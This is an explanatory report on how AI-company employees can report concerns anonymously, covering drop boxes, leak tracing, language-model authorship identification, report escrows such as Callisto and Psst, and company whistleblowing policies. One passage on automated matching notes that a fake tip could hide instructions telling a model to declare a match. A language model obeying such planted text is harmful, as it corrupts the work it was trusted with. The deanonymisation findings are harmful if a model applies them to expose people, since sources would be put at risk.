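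### Drop boxes with a code name

SecureDrop is an open-source drop box that news organisations run themselves. The programmer Aaron Swartz wrote the first version in 2012, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, has managed it since 2013. Sources can reach it only through Tor, as the Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart* explains. A tip then goes through four steps:

1. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page and receives a random code name. The journalists see a different random name for the same person.
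2. The source types a message or uploads a file, and the server encrypts it for storage.
3. A journalist downloads the tip and opens it in an environment that is cut off from the internet, in case the file contains malware.
4. The journalist replies through the server, and the source reads the reply by returning with the code name. Neither needs the other's email address or phone number.

SecureDrop does not record the source's internet address or details of their computer, and the only message time it stores is that of each source's latest message. Its main weakness is that the server encrypts a tip only after receiving it, so an attacker who controls the server can read tips and code names as they arrive. Readable text may also stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours.

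This is one reason newsrooms have to keep the servers on their own premises. Another is that a court order must then go to the newsroom, which can fight it, whereas an outside hosting company might hand over the data without the newsroom knowing. A nonprofit tip line should run its own servers for the same reasons. The hardware costs only $2,200 to $2,400, but staff need training and an administrator has to maintain it.

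Auditors have found few serious faults in the code. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) lists three vulnerabilities on the server side and 15 recommendations for strengthening it. In February 2026, Femmer and Sesterhenn spent 16 person-days auditing the new application in which journalists read tips. Their *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* (2026) reports one medium-severity problem and three minor ones. The medium one would let an attacker read journalists' replies, but only after taking over an isolated component, which the auditors thought would be very hard. They also questioned the assumption that everyone involved acts in good faith, because someone could coerce an administrator, who can compromise the whole system.

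The server-side encryption is a design flaw that code fixes cannot remove. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed*, a new protocol is meant to solve it. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes and formally analyses this protocol, which keeps the tip encrypted all the way from source to journalist and does not require the source to store anything on their device. The foundation planned to start integrating the protocol in 2026. Until that work is finished, sources have to trust whoever runs the server.

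GlobaLeaks, free software developed in Italy, works much like SecureDrop but suits any organisation, including companies and anti-corruption agencies. The tipster fills in a questionnaire and receives a 16-digit receipt, which serves the same purpose as SecureDrop's code name. The operator can let people connect with an ordinary browser as well as through Tor. An ordinary browser is easier for the tipster, but whoever runs the local network can then see that they visited a whistleblowing site.

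### Hiding among a newspaper's readers

To use either drop box, a source has to visit a site made for whistleblowers. Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022) held workshops with British news organisations and concluded that first contact between source and reporter was the weak point. In *CoverDrop*, they proposed hiding that contact inside a news app that many people already have. The *Guardian* launched a version of their system, called Secure Messaging, in June 2025.

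Every copy of the *Guardian* app regularly sends a small encrypted message, and nearly all of these are dummies. When a reader writes to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of the next dummy. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, explain how it reaches the journalist:

1. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, so that all messages are the same length. More than 800 characters usually fit.
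2. The app encrypts the message for the journalist, and then encrypts the result again for a server on the *Guardian*'s premises.
3. The server removes the outer layer, throws away the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It adds new dummies so that every batch it publishes is the same size.
4. The journalist's computer downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. It succeeds only with those meant for that journalist.

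Replies travel back the same way. Every copy of the app downloads them, but only the source's phone can open the one meant for it. Each phone holds a locked file of a fixed size, whether or not its owner has written to a journalist, so finding the file on a seized phone doesn't show that the owner contacted one. Someone who secretly copied the file at two different times could notice a change, but the designers assume that users would know if someone had taken their phone.

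The table compares what different parties can learn from the two systems.

| Party | SecureDrop | CoverDrop in the *Guardian* app |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with monitoring software on the device | Potentially everything | Potentially everything |
| Local network or internet provider | That the person uses Tor | That the person has the app |
| Someone who controls the newsroom's server | Tips and code names as they arrive | Which messages are real and which journalist they are for, but not the text |
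| Reader of the tip | The tip and a code name | The tip and a random key |
| Someone who seizes the source's device | Perhaps traces of Tor, and the code name if the source wrote it down | A locked file that every user has |

CoverDrop is slow and carries only text, so sources who want to send documents must use another route, such as SecureDrop or the post. All CoverDrop sources also have to trust the newsroom, because anyone with the keys to the *Guardian*'s server could work out which phones had sent real messages. The small message size would be awkward for a verified tip line. A typical blind-signature token would fit in one message, but a ring signature covering 500 colleagues would need more than 30 messages.

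The *Guardian* says the system brings in tips of "much higher quality" (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips*). That is the newspaper's own impression, and it doesn't show whether the sources stayed safe. Other organisations can use the code for free, but the protection depends on the app having many ordinary users. If only whistleblowers installed a nonprofit's app, it would give them no cover, so that nonprofit would do better to work with a newspaper.

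### Logs, marked copies and timing

Companies can find a source without intercepting anything. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, mailed a paper copy of a secret report to The Intercept. When a reporter asked the government about the document, officials noticed creases in the copy, which suggested that someone had printed it. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the news site, which she had written to about a podcast.

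The Intercept also published a scan that still contained the tiny yellow dots many colour printers add to record the date and their serial number. Employers can mark copies on purpose too. In 2022 Elon Musk said that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, but with a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences in each copy. Twelve such gaps can make 4,096 different copies. Retyping the email would remove the pattern, but a company could also vary the wording, and a language model could produce thousands of versions in minutes. The tipster therefore shouldn't quote the document at all.

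Timing can narrow the search further. Suppose most people opened a report in the spring, one person opened it on a Wednesday, and a regulator contacts the company about it that Friday. The company will probably suspect that person first. Tipsters often want to check a detail before they report it, but opening the file again creates a new entry in the log.

AI companies can automate much of this work, as OpenAI's security team reportedly did with a custom version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company had previously advertised for investigators who could detect insider threats "by correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. Searching access records does not require a model that can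 identify people by their writing, but such models now exist.

### Recognising the writer

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could name the author of a single anonymous text. The models had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

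On a sample of 2,000 reviews, the model's accuracy at identifying the reviewer rose from 55% to 76% when it also received a list of 3,672 reviewers. Accuracy could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. An employer trying to identify a tipster would not have this gap, because it would have a complete list of its staff.

These results are especially worrying for AI researchers, because the ICML reviewers were their peers. Many had published papers from which the model could have learned their style and interests. Desai and colleagues also had the model rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A model that is given only the tip is therefore unlikely to identify an engineer who has published nothing. Short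 texts are also harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of only 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

The engineer's employer, however, may have years of their emails and Slack messages. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how much past writing helps to identify an author, using news articles and an older model, GPT-4.1. When the system searched for candidates by itself, its list of 20 names included the true author only 1.2% of the time. With a database of authors' earlier articles, this rose to 78%. News articles differ from engineers' tips, and a list of 20 names does not identify the author, but a company that searched its own archive would probably do much better than a stranger.

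The facts in a text can also identify its writer, whatever the style. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, without their names or direct links. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the users (67%). About 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

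Those users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful than a whistleblower would be. In a more realistic test, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. It identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as Lermen and colleagues could tell by checking the matches themselves.

A stylistic match is still weak proof of authorship, because models can also imitate people's writing. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users it could already recognise. For 74 of the 166 users, the model then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated. Someone could therefore use a model to write a tip that appears to come from a colleague, and an employer that trusted a model's attribution would suspect the wrong person.

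### From 4,000 people to three

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 staff, and a tip quotes a test report stored on its servers. Sixty people have access to the file. According to the log, 12 of them opened it in the month before the tip, and the writing fits only three of those. The table shows how each clue shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the tip. It also gives the group's size in bits, where each bit stands for one halving. The full staff is about 12 bits, so an investigator would need about 12 well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the source.

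| What the company knows | People left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| The source works here | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| The source had access to the file | 60 | 5.9 |
| The source opened it that month | 12 | 3.6 |
| The source writes like this | 3 | 1.6 |

The company never had to break any encryption. Even with a flawless proof of employment and a perfectly hidden connection, the source would have had only the 12 bits in the first row, and the contents of the tip gave away more than ten of them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop* acknowledges this problem, saying that the set of potential whistleblowers for a story is "often quite small".

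Even 1.6 bits may overstate the sender's anonymity, because it applies only if the three people are equally likely to have sent the tip. If one of them had complained about the test in a meeting, the company might assign an 80% chance to that person and 10% to each of the others, which leaves about 0.9 bits.

### What a tip line can do

A tip line can make the group larger again, but each method weakens the evidence. The next table continues the example with invented numbers and adds the methods one at a time.

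| Measure | People left | Bits left | Cost to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the tip | 12 | 3.6 | Exact quotations disappear, and the meaning may change |
| Wait until 40 people have opened the file | 40 | 5.3 | The warning may come too late |
| Leave out figures found only in the file, so that anyone briefed on the results could be the source | 150 | 7.2 | Investigators have less to check |
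| Use only what staff heard at a large meeting | 600 | 9.2 | The claim becomes vaguer and may be second-hand |

**Paraphrase.** Rewriting a tip hides the writer better if it targets their habits. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, then rewrite the text to hide them. They measured how well a trained classifier could recognise ten bloggers, using a score that counts both misses and false matches. The score fell from 66 to 26, compared with 37 for ordinary paraphrasing. When an attacker knew about the method and retrained the classifier on rewritten text, the score for a set of online reviews still fell from 77 to 35.

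The stronger models in the study by Desai and colleagues also became worse at naming authors after the text was rewritten. For a set of private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. Accuracy hardly changed for research papers, presumably because paraphrasing doesn't hide what a paper is about.

Rewriting a tip to hide its author's style can also change its meaning. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a blogger had mentioned an article on "human stupidity", and the rewritten version called it a piece about "human behavior patterns". A similar change could turn a failed safety test into an evaluation that raised questions, so the tipster should compare the new version with the original line by line. They also shouldn't paste the tip into their employer's chatbot. Khan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a good laptop, which avoids sending the text to any company.

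Waiting before sending a tip weakens the link between the tip and a recent entry in the access log. This works well for a report about something that has already happened, such as a false statement to a regulator, but badly for a warning about a model due for release next week. A random delay of a few days would hide when the tipster was online, but it would add few names to the list of people who had opened the file. A line that holds tips until a second person reports the same thing also delays them, but the tipster can't choose for how long.

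Each additional fact in a tip makes the tipster easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to link pairs of Reddit accounts belonging to the same user by the films discussed on each. They succeeded for 3% of users whose accounts had one film in common and 48% of those whose accounts had ten or more. A long exchange between a tipster and a reader carries the same risk, though each answer may seem harmless. The reader should keep a list of everything the tipster has revealed and consider it as a whole before asking for more.

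The line can lose less evidence by keeping two versions of the tip. An expert checks the tip using the full version, while the company or regulator receives only a general one. This is probably the best compromise, because the company can't compare details with its logs if it never sees them. But the tipster then depends on the expert's discretion, and a court could order the line to hand over the full version.

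**Common knowledge.** If the system allows two-way replies, the reader can also ask the tipster who else knows each fact. When only a few people know it, the reader may be able to find a public document that supports the same point and cite that instead. But tipsters can misjudge how many people know a fact, especially at companies that keep projects secret even from other staff.

A tip line could refuse to pass on any fact known to fewer than, say, 50 people. This rule would block some of the most serious tips, such as a dangerous test result that only the five people who ran the test have seen. The tipster should therefore be able to waive the rule after the reader has told them how few people know the fact.

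## Holding a tip until a second person reports the same thing

If only five people have seen a dangerous test result, all five may be willing to report it but stay silent, because each would have to go first without knowing whether anyone would follow. Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber Files, waited many months for worried colleagues to step forward before he did, according to GIJN.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) illustrates this first-mover problem with an image borrowed from economics, in which hungry penguins crowd the edge of an ice floe but none dives for fish first because there may be a killer whale in the water. The paper deals mainly with sexual harassment at universities and gives two reasons to prefer reporting second. A lone accuser is easier to punish and discredit, and a victim may not be sure that what happened was wrong until they learn that somebody else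 objected too. The second reason probably matters even more for AI staff, who often have to judge whether a release is dangerous even when it is legal.

An information escrow keeps reports sealed until enough of them match. Someone who files a report never knows whether it is the first or the second, so nobody has to knowingly go first.

### What an escrow gains and loses

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors harass up to four students each. Without an escrow, 10% of victims complain openly, and 20% of the others complain once somebody else has. With an escrow, 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent deposit a complaint, but so do 5% of those who would have complained openly. When the escrow released complaints after two deposits, a harasser's chance of facing an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%.

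About three quarters of the deposits never found a match. When the escrow required three deposits to open, 97.1% went unmatched, and harassers were slightly less likely to face an investigation than with no escrow. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students for guesses, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the results is more useful. An escrow helps most when few people would speak openly and several people know about the same wrongdoing. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow lowered the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%.

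They concede several other risks. Somebody who harasses only one person becomes safer, because that victim's deposit will never be matched. Investigators who get used to matched complaints may take lone ones less seriously. Depositors can collude, or make a false deposit to find out about other people's. A falsely accused person may learn of the complaint years later, when they can no longer find evidence for their defence. This last risk matters less for an AI company, which normally keeps records of its tests, than for a professor trying to remember a conversation.

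To limit these risks, Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor drop the condition at any time and go ahead alone. They would bar withdrawals for the first year or two to make fishing less attractive. They also tentatively prefer setting the trigger at two for everybody.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes letting each depositor choose a trigger, the minimum number of reports, including their own, that must open together. If three people report the same matter with triggers of two, three and five, all three reports stay sealed. If a fourth person then reports it with a trigger of three, the reports with triggers of two, three and three open together, and the one with a trigger of five stays sealed. The paper suggests that somebody accusing their employer might want 50 or more fellow accusers, since one or two may offer little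 protection.

### How Callisto seals a report with mathematics

The nonprofit Callisto built an online system for reporting sexual assault on American campuses. By 2018 it served 13 universities. According to Callisto's figures, which Arun and colleagues relay, survivors who visited its site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. These figures are weak evidence for escrow, because people who look up a reporting site are already more likely to report, and the site offered other help too.

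The campus system relied on one trusted organisation. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer version that keeps a report sealed even from Callisto's staff. It uses threshold secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a key into pieces. A set number of pieces is enough to recover the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, each piece is a point on a hidden straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis.

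1. The reporter identifies the accused by an email address, phone number or social media page. The reporter's browser disguises this identifier and sends it to a key server, which scrambles it with a secret number and returns it. The server does not learn whom the report concerns, but the same identifier always gives the same result.
2. From that result, the browser calculates a matching tag and a line. Two people who name the same person get the same tag and the same line without ever being in contact.
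3. The browser picks one point on the line, using a number derived from the reporter's account.
4. The browser encrypts the report so that opening it requires the line's key. It locks the point so that only an outside lawyer can read it, and sends everything to a database with the tag.
5. When the database finds two reports with the same tag, the lawyer unlocks both points, works out the line and opens both reports.

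A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17. The line is *y* = 5 + 3*x*, so the key is 5. Reporter A holds the point (2, 11). Reporter B holds (6, 6), because 5 + 3 × 6 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17.

The lawyer first finds the slope of the line through A's and B's points. From A's point to B's, *y* changes by 6 − 11 = −5 and *x* by 6 − 2 = 4, so the slope is −5 divided by 4. Dividing by 4 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 13, because 4 × 13 = 52, which equals 1 modulo 17. The slope is therefore −5 × 13 = −65, which equals 3 modulo 17. The key is the value of *y* where the line meets the vertical axis, which is 11 − 3 × 2 = 5.

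A's point alone gives the lawyer no information about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits the point. A key of 0 fits with a slope of 14, a key of 1 with a slope of 5, and a key of 7 with a slope of 2. Callisto does the same calculation with a 78-digit prime number in place of 17.

Someone who reports the same person twice produces the same point both times, so they would need a second account to open the seal alone. A tip line would therefore need the duplicate controls described earlier, such as one-time tags.

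#### Guessing the label

The key server is the scheme's weak point. Because the line depends only on the accused's identifier, someone who stole the server's secret number could try one name after another until a tag matched. Rajan and colleagues split the number between two servers and limit how often anyone can query them.

Arun and colleagues point out two further attacks. Whoever controls the key server can see who is using it and when, so a perpetrator who controlled it and saw a victim log in soon after an assault could guess that the victim was reporting it. Anybody who looked up one person's tag and also broke into the database could count the reports against that person.

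Guessing would be much easier on an AI tip line that used broad labels. Ten companies and twenty types of concern would produce only 200 labels, so an attacker could look up all of them even if the server allowed only a few queries an hour.

Arun and colleagues propose dividing the work among several independent organisations, so that nobody can open a report early without compromising about half of them. Users would register before they had anything to report, and the organisations would file decoy reports at random times to hide the real ones. Rajan and colleagues reply that people find it hard to trust a group in which nobody is clearly accountable, and that whoever registers the users learns who is likely to use the service. Registering all employees when they are hired would avoid singling out likely users, but probably few AI companies would cooperate unless the law required it.

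### Psst's digital safe

The nonprofit Psst opened its digital safe in January 2025. GIJN reports that Psst modelled it loosely on Callisto. Psst says that the depositor's browser encrypts the deposit and that only Psst's legal team holds the key. The company's name and the depositor's area of work stay readable so that the team can look for matches. According to TIME, depositors choose these details and the subject of their concern from drop-down menus.

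A depositor can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, and Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days. They can instead ask the lawyers to contact them only if someone else reports a similar concern. AIWI's *Psst* lists the service as free and available in the United States and Britain.

If a depositor asks them to wait, Psst's lawyers promise not to open the deposit before there is a match, but Psst's encryption, unlike Callisto's, doesn't prevent them from doing so. TIME notes that an adversary could sue Psst to get the key. Psst says it would fight any such attempt, and lawyer–client privilege should help. Callisto's designers, who were more cautious, reasoned that a court could order any employee who held a key to use it, so they gave the keys only to outside lawyers whose communications with the people who report are privileged.

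When two deposits match, Psst's lawyers decrypt them and contact each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together. The lawyers then check the story, gather documents and help the depositors decide whether to go to a regulator, Congress or a journalist. A depositor can stop at any point, and can hide their name from Psst by giving an email address that does not identify them.

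In its first year, 55 employees used a test version of the safe. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder who became executive director in February 2026 (Psst, 2026), told GIJN that the system had found at least one match. Most people wanted legal advice straight away, and that was probably a bigger attraction than matching. Even if the method worked perfectly, 55 deposits from across the technology industry and government would produce few matches.

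One of Psst's first cases shows the value of acting as a group. Several former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had provided the information, so it could not target one person. The employees were already a group, though, so the case does not show that an escrow can bring strangers together.

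In August 2025 Psst's staff were still matching deposits themselves, according to Semafor. The Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that would match them automatically. The depositor's device encrypts the tip for Psst, splits the result into fragments and sends them to independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough tips carry the same labels. Psst can rebuild a tip without every fragment, so one broken or dishonest server cannot block it. The design would stop Psst's lawyers from opening a lone deposit unless several servers released its fragments without a match.

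### Matching a hazard

Callisto can match reports automatically because an email address or phone number points to one person, but a hazard has no such identifier. Two engineers may both worry about a model that helps people make pathogens, but one might report a "biosecurity failure" and the other "pressure to approve a release". A system that compares scrambled labels would not match these reports, because labels that differ by even one letter produce completely different tags.

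The lab's solution is a short list of issue types. According to its project page, two reports match if they name the same company and the same type of issue, such as "AI safety". This finds more matches, but some will be meaningless. One engineer might have evidence that the company faked a test, while another might think the safety team is too small. Ayres and Unkovic foresaw that if an escrow pairs a serious complaint with a trivial one, the person with the serious complaint ends up almost as exposed as if they had come forward alone.

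Specific labels would avoid most false matches. Callisto accepts several identifiers for one person and matches two reports if they share any one of them. An AI tip line could likewise ask for a model's internal code name, the name of a test and the title of a document. But the company also knows these names and could use them to search for tips about its own projects.

Gibson has sketched another approach, in which a closed language model compares the full text of deposits and a human lawyer reads them only if they match. A model could recognise that the two engineers were describing the same danger, but it would have to read the tips unencrypted, so depositors would need to trust whoever ran it. The lab has explored running the matching software in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, although some manufacturers' chips of this kind have a history of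 security flaws. A fake tip could also contain hidden instructions for the model to declare a match. For the few dozen deposits that Psst has received, careful lawyers are probably safer and more accurate.

### When only a few people know

In the simulation by Ayres and Unkovic, 14% of all victims used the escrow. The table applies this rate to groups of AI staff who know about the same danger, assuming that each person decides independently.

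| People who know | Nobody deposits | Exactly one deposits | Two or more deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 5 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 60 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Among the five people who ran a dangerous test, a single unmatched warning is more than twice as likely as a match. If only 2% of staff would use the escrow, even a group of 60 would produce a match only about a third of the time. Arun and colleagues thought a threshold of 50 matching reports might suit accusations against an employer, but almost no AI team could meet it.

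Companies can make the groups even smaller by restricting who sees which information. Two people may then know different parts of the same story, and their tips may look unrelated.

Ayres and Unkovic also considered a broader trigger that would unseal the reports if four of them concerned the same department within three years, even if they named different people. They tentatively rejected it as too complicated to explain. It might work better for reports about AI companies, because four separate complaints about one safety team could reveal a problem that no single complaint proves. Each depositor would have to agree to the broader trigger in advance, since it might group them with people whose concerns they do not share.

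### When waiting is dangerous

Sexual harassers often repeat their behaviour, so a report that waits a year for a match can still protect the next victim. But a warning about an AI model due out within days may be useless if it is held until after the release. Waiting can also cause the person who submitted the tip to lose legal protection. In Europe, workers must usually wait three months before going public, and that period probably does not start while the tip is sealed, because no authority has received it.

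The right to go ahead alone helps only if the depositor remembers to use it. A tip line could also ask when the danger will become urgent, such as the date of a planned release, and open the deposit to a lawyer a week before that date even without a match. The lawyer should contact the depositor before telling anyone else, because a depositor who chose to wait for a colleague has not agreed to go to a regulator alone. If the danger is only days away, the tip line should advise against waiting.

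### Fake tips from the company

A company that suspected a leak could ask a loyal employee to deposit a fake tip about the same test. If the line introduced matched depositors to each other, the company might learn the real tipster's name. Psst keeps depositors apart, but a call from its lawyers would still reveal that somebody else had reported something similar. The company could then check its access logs, which may list only a dozen people.

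Arun and colleagues accept that every escrow is vulnerable to fake reports filed to detect real ones, and that the main defence has to be non-technical, such as making fake reports a crime. To support this, their design ties each report to a real identity, which a designated authority learns once there is a match. The design also stops someone from setting a trigger of 5,000 reports and safely checking for other reports, because a fake report can detect only reports that would open at the same time as the fake. *Cryptography for #MeToo*, which proposes a similar escrow called WhoToo, also aims to make false accusations traceable.

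These measures deter people who fear exposure. An employee acting on the company's orders has less to fear, although the company would be badly embarrassed if the order came out. Under Arun and colleagues' design, the authority would learn honest tipsters' names too, which would put off many of the people an anonymous line is meant for.

A line that keeps its tipsters anonymous has other options. Its lawyers could question the earlier depositor first and contact the later one only once they were satisfied that the match was real. They could also warn everyone in advance that they would offer conversations to some unmatched depositors at random, so that a call would no longer prove that a match existed. Requiring three tips instead of two would help much less. If 20 people each had a 14% chance of making a deposit, the chance of opening the seal would fall from 79% to 54%, while the company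 would need to submit only one more fake tip.

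## Reporting channels open to AI staff today

Except for Psst, the channels open to AI staff in December 2026 act on each report as it arrives, so each person reports alone. Most people report to their employer first. In 2021, three quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first raised the matter internally, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). But 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first.

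The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, reporting inside the company first would make retaliation about six times as likely, but the true multiple could be much lower. Neither figure separates reports to anonymous hotlines from conversations with a manager.

### Company lines

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure. OpenAI (2026) dates its round-the-clock Integrity Line to April 2024, and a January 2026 revision of its *Raising Concerns Policy* explains what happens to a report of misconduct:

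1. An employee, contractor or anyone else working for OpenAI reports in writing or by phone, with or without a name. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports.
2. The Compliance team, which manages the line, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then picks an investigating team that has no conflict of interest.
3. The investigators gather documents and interview people. They can put questions to an anonymous reporter through the line.
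4. The company gives the reporter an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

The policy has a different process for an "AI safety concern", such as weak safeguards or a gap in testing. Compliance and subject experts assess whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline. The only commitment to an anonymous reporter is to tell them when the review has ended.

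How an engineer words a report can therefore matter a good deal. An engineer whose managers decided to release a model despite seeing a bad test result has a safety concern. If somebody deliberately broke company policy by hiding the result from managers, the engineer should also call it misconduct.

OpenAI's policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct, and its security team is one of the teams that may lead an investigation. That team has reportedly used a custom ChatGPT to look for leakers, so an engineer who has also spoken to a reporter has some reason to avoid the tip line.

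OpenAI's policy doesn't describe any way to verify that a person reporting anonymously works there. Verification matters less for a company than for a regulator, because the company can look up the test or meeting the report mentions. Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy now names Congress among those authorities, which removes a doubt Wilson and colleagues raised in 2025.

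AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and counts eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations as largely or partly met. It welcomes the new deadlines, though it doesn't mention that they appear only under misconduct. It also welcomes the larger role for Compliance, because OpenAI's lawyers had been heavily involved before and a company's lawyers have to act in its interest. But AIWI found no way to appeal. The promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing identifying details appears only in the appendix for the European Union.

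Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. NAVEX, a hotline company, runs a site where staff can report anonymously. Its system gives each reporter a key and a password so they can return to answer questions.

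The report goes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if it concerns the officer's behaviour. This only partly removes the conflict of interest, because the officer's job is to see that the company follows the scaling policy, and so almost any report of a breach reflects on the officer's work. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but describes neither as anonymous.

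Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Google pointed the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies cover whistleblowing (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). xAI told the institute that it kept its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). That is a weak reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their policies for their own staff. Microsoft's public code of conduct directs people to an integrity portal and a phone line that accept anonymous reports, but has no separate procedure for AI safety.

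### The internal process that SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to run an anonymous internal process. It serves the risk-management staff whom the law protects and calls "covered employees", and takes their good-faith reports of catastrophic danger or of a breach of the state's AI transparency act. The company then has two duties:

- It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
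- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, a company in practice needs a two-way anonymous inbox. The quarterly duty makes it harder for middle managers to hide a warning, but it also shows the report to more people who might recognise its author, and SB 53 does not require companies to paraphrase it first. SB 53 also does not set a deadline for finishing an investigation or require the company to delay a release. If a model is due out in ten days, the first monthly update may arrive after the launch.

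Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The narrow definition also reduces staff anonymity. If a company with 4,000 staff lets only its 60 risk specialists use its tip line, anyone trying to identify the source of a report starts with 60 candidates instead of 4,000. OpenAI's policy has no such limit. AIWI praises this as generous to the other staff, but it also helps the specialists, because their reports could have come from anyone at the company.

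AIWI finds that OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may have all of these in practice. AIWI also faults the policy for not promising a notice of employees' rights that is both yearly and always on display. That criticism is too strict, because SB 53 lets a company choose between a permanent notice in the workplace and a written notice each year.

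### The Publish Your Policies campaign

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations, scholars and former AI staff signed on. Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists the supporting groups. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its full policy, including who may report, who investigates, the deadlines and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many reporters later left the company.

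Of the six companies that AIWI rated, OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, before the campaign began, and Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs by then, and no company had reached Level 2. Anthropic committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows its policy, but not to publishing the results. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

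AIWI describes Anthropic as the first of these companies to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but the timing makes this doubtful. Anthropic published two weeks before SB 53's internal process became compulsory, and OpenAI published a revised policy citing the law 11 days after the process became compulsory. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their policies, so the campaign may have influenced that decision. But the law explains at least as well why both companies were working on the subject that winter.

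AI companies have little reason to keep their reporting procedures secret, since a list of deadlines and job titles would not help a competitor. The Information reports that AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, but that objection is to what staff might disclose. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published figures on their whistleblowing cases. An AI company that did the same would have to group its figures carefully, because if it announced that it had received one report about model testing in the spring, colleagues might guess who sent it.

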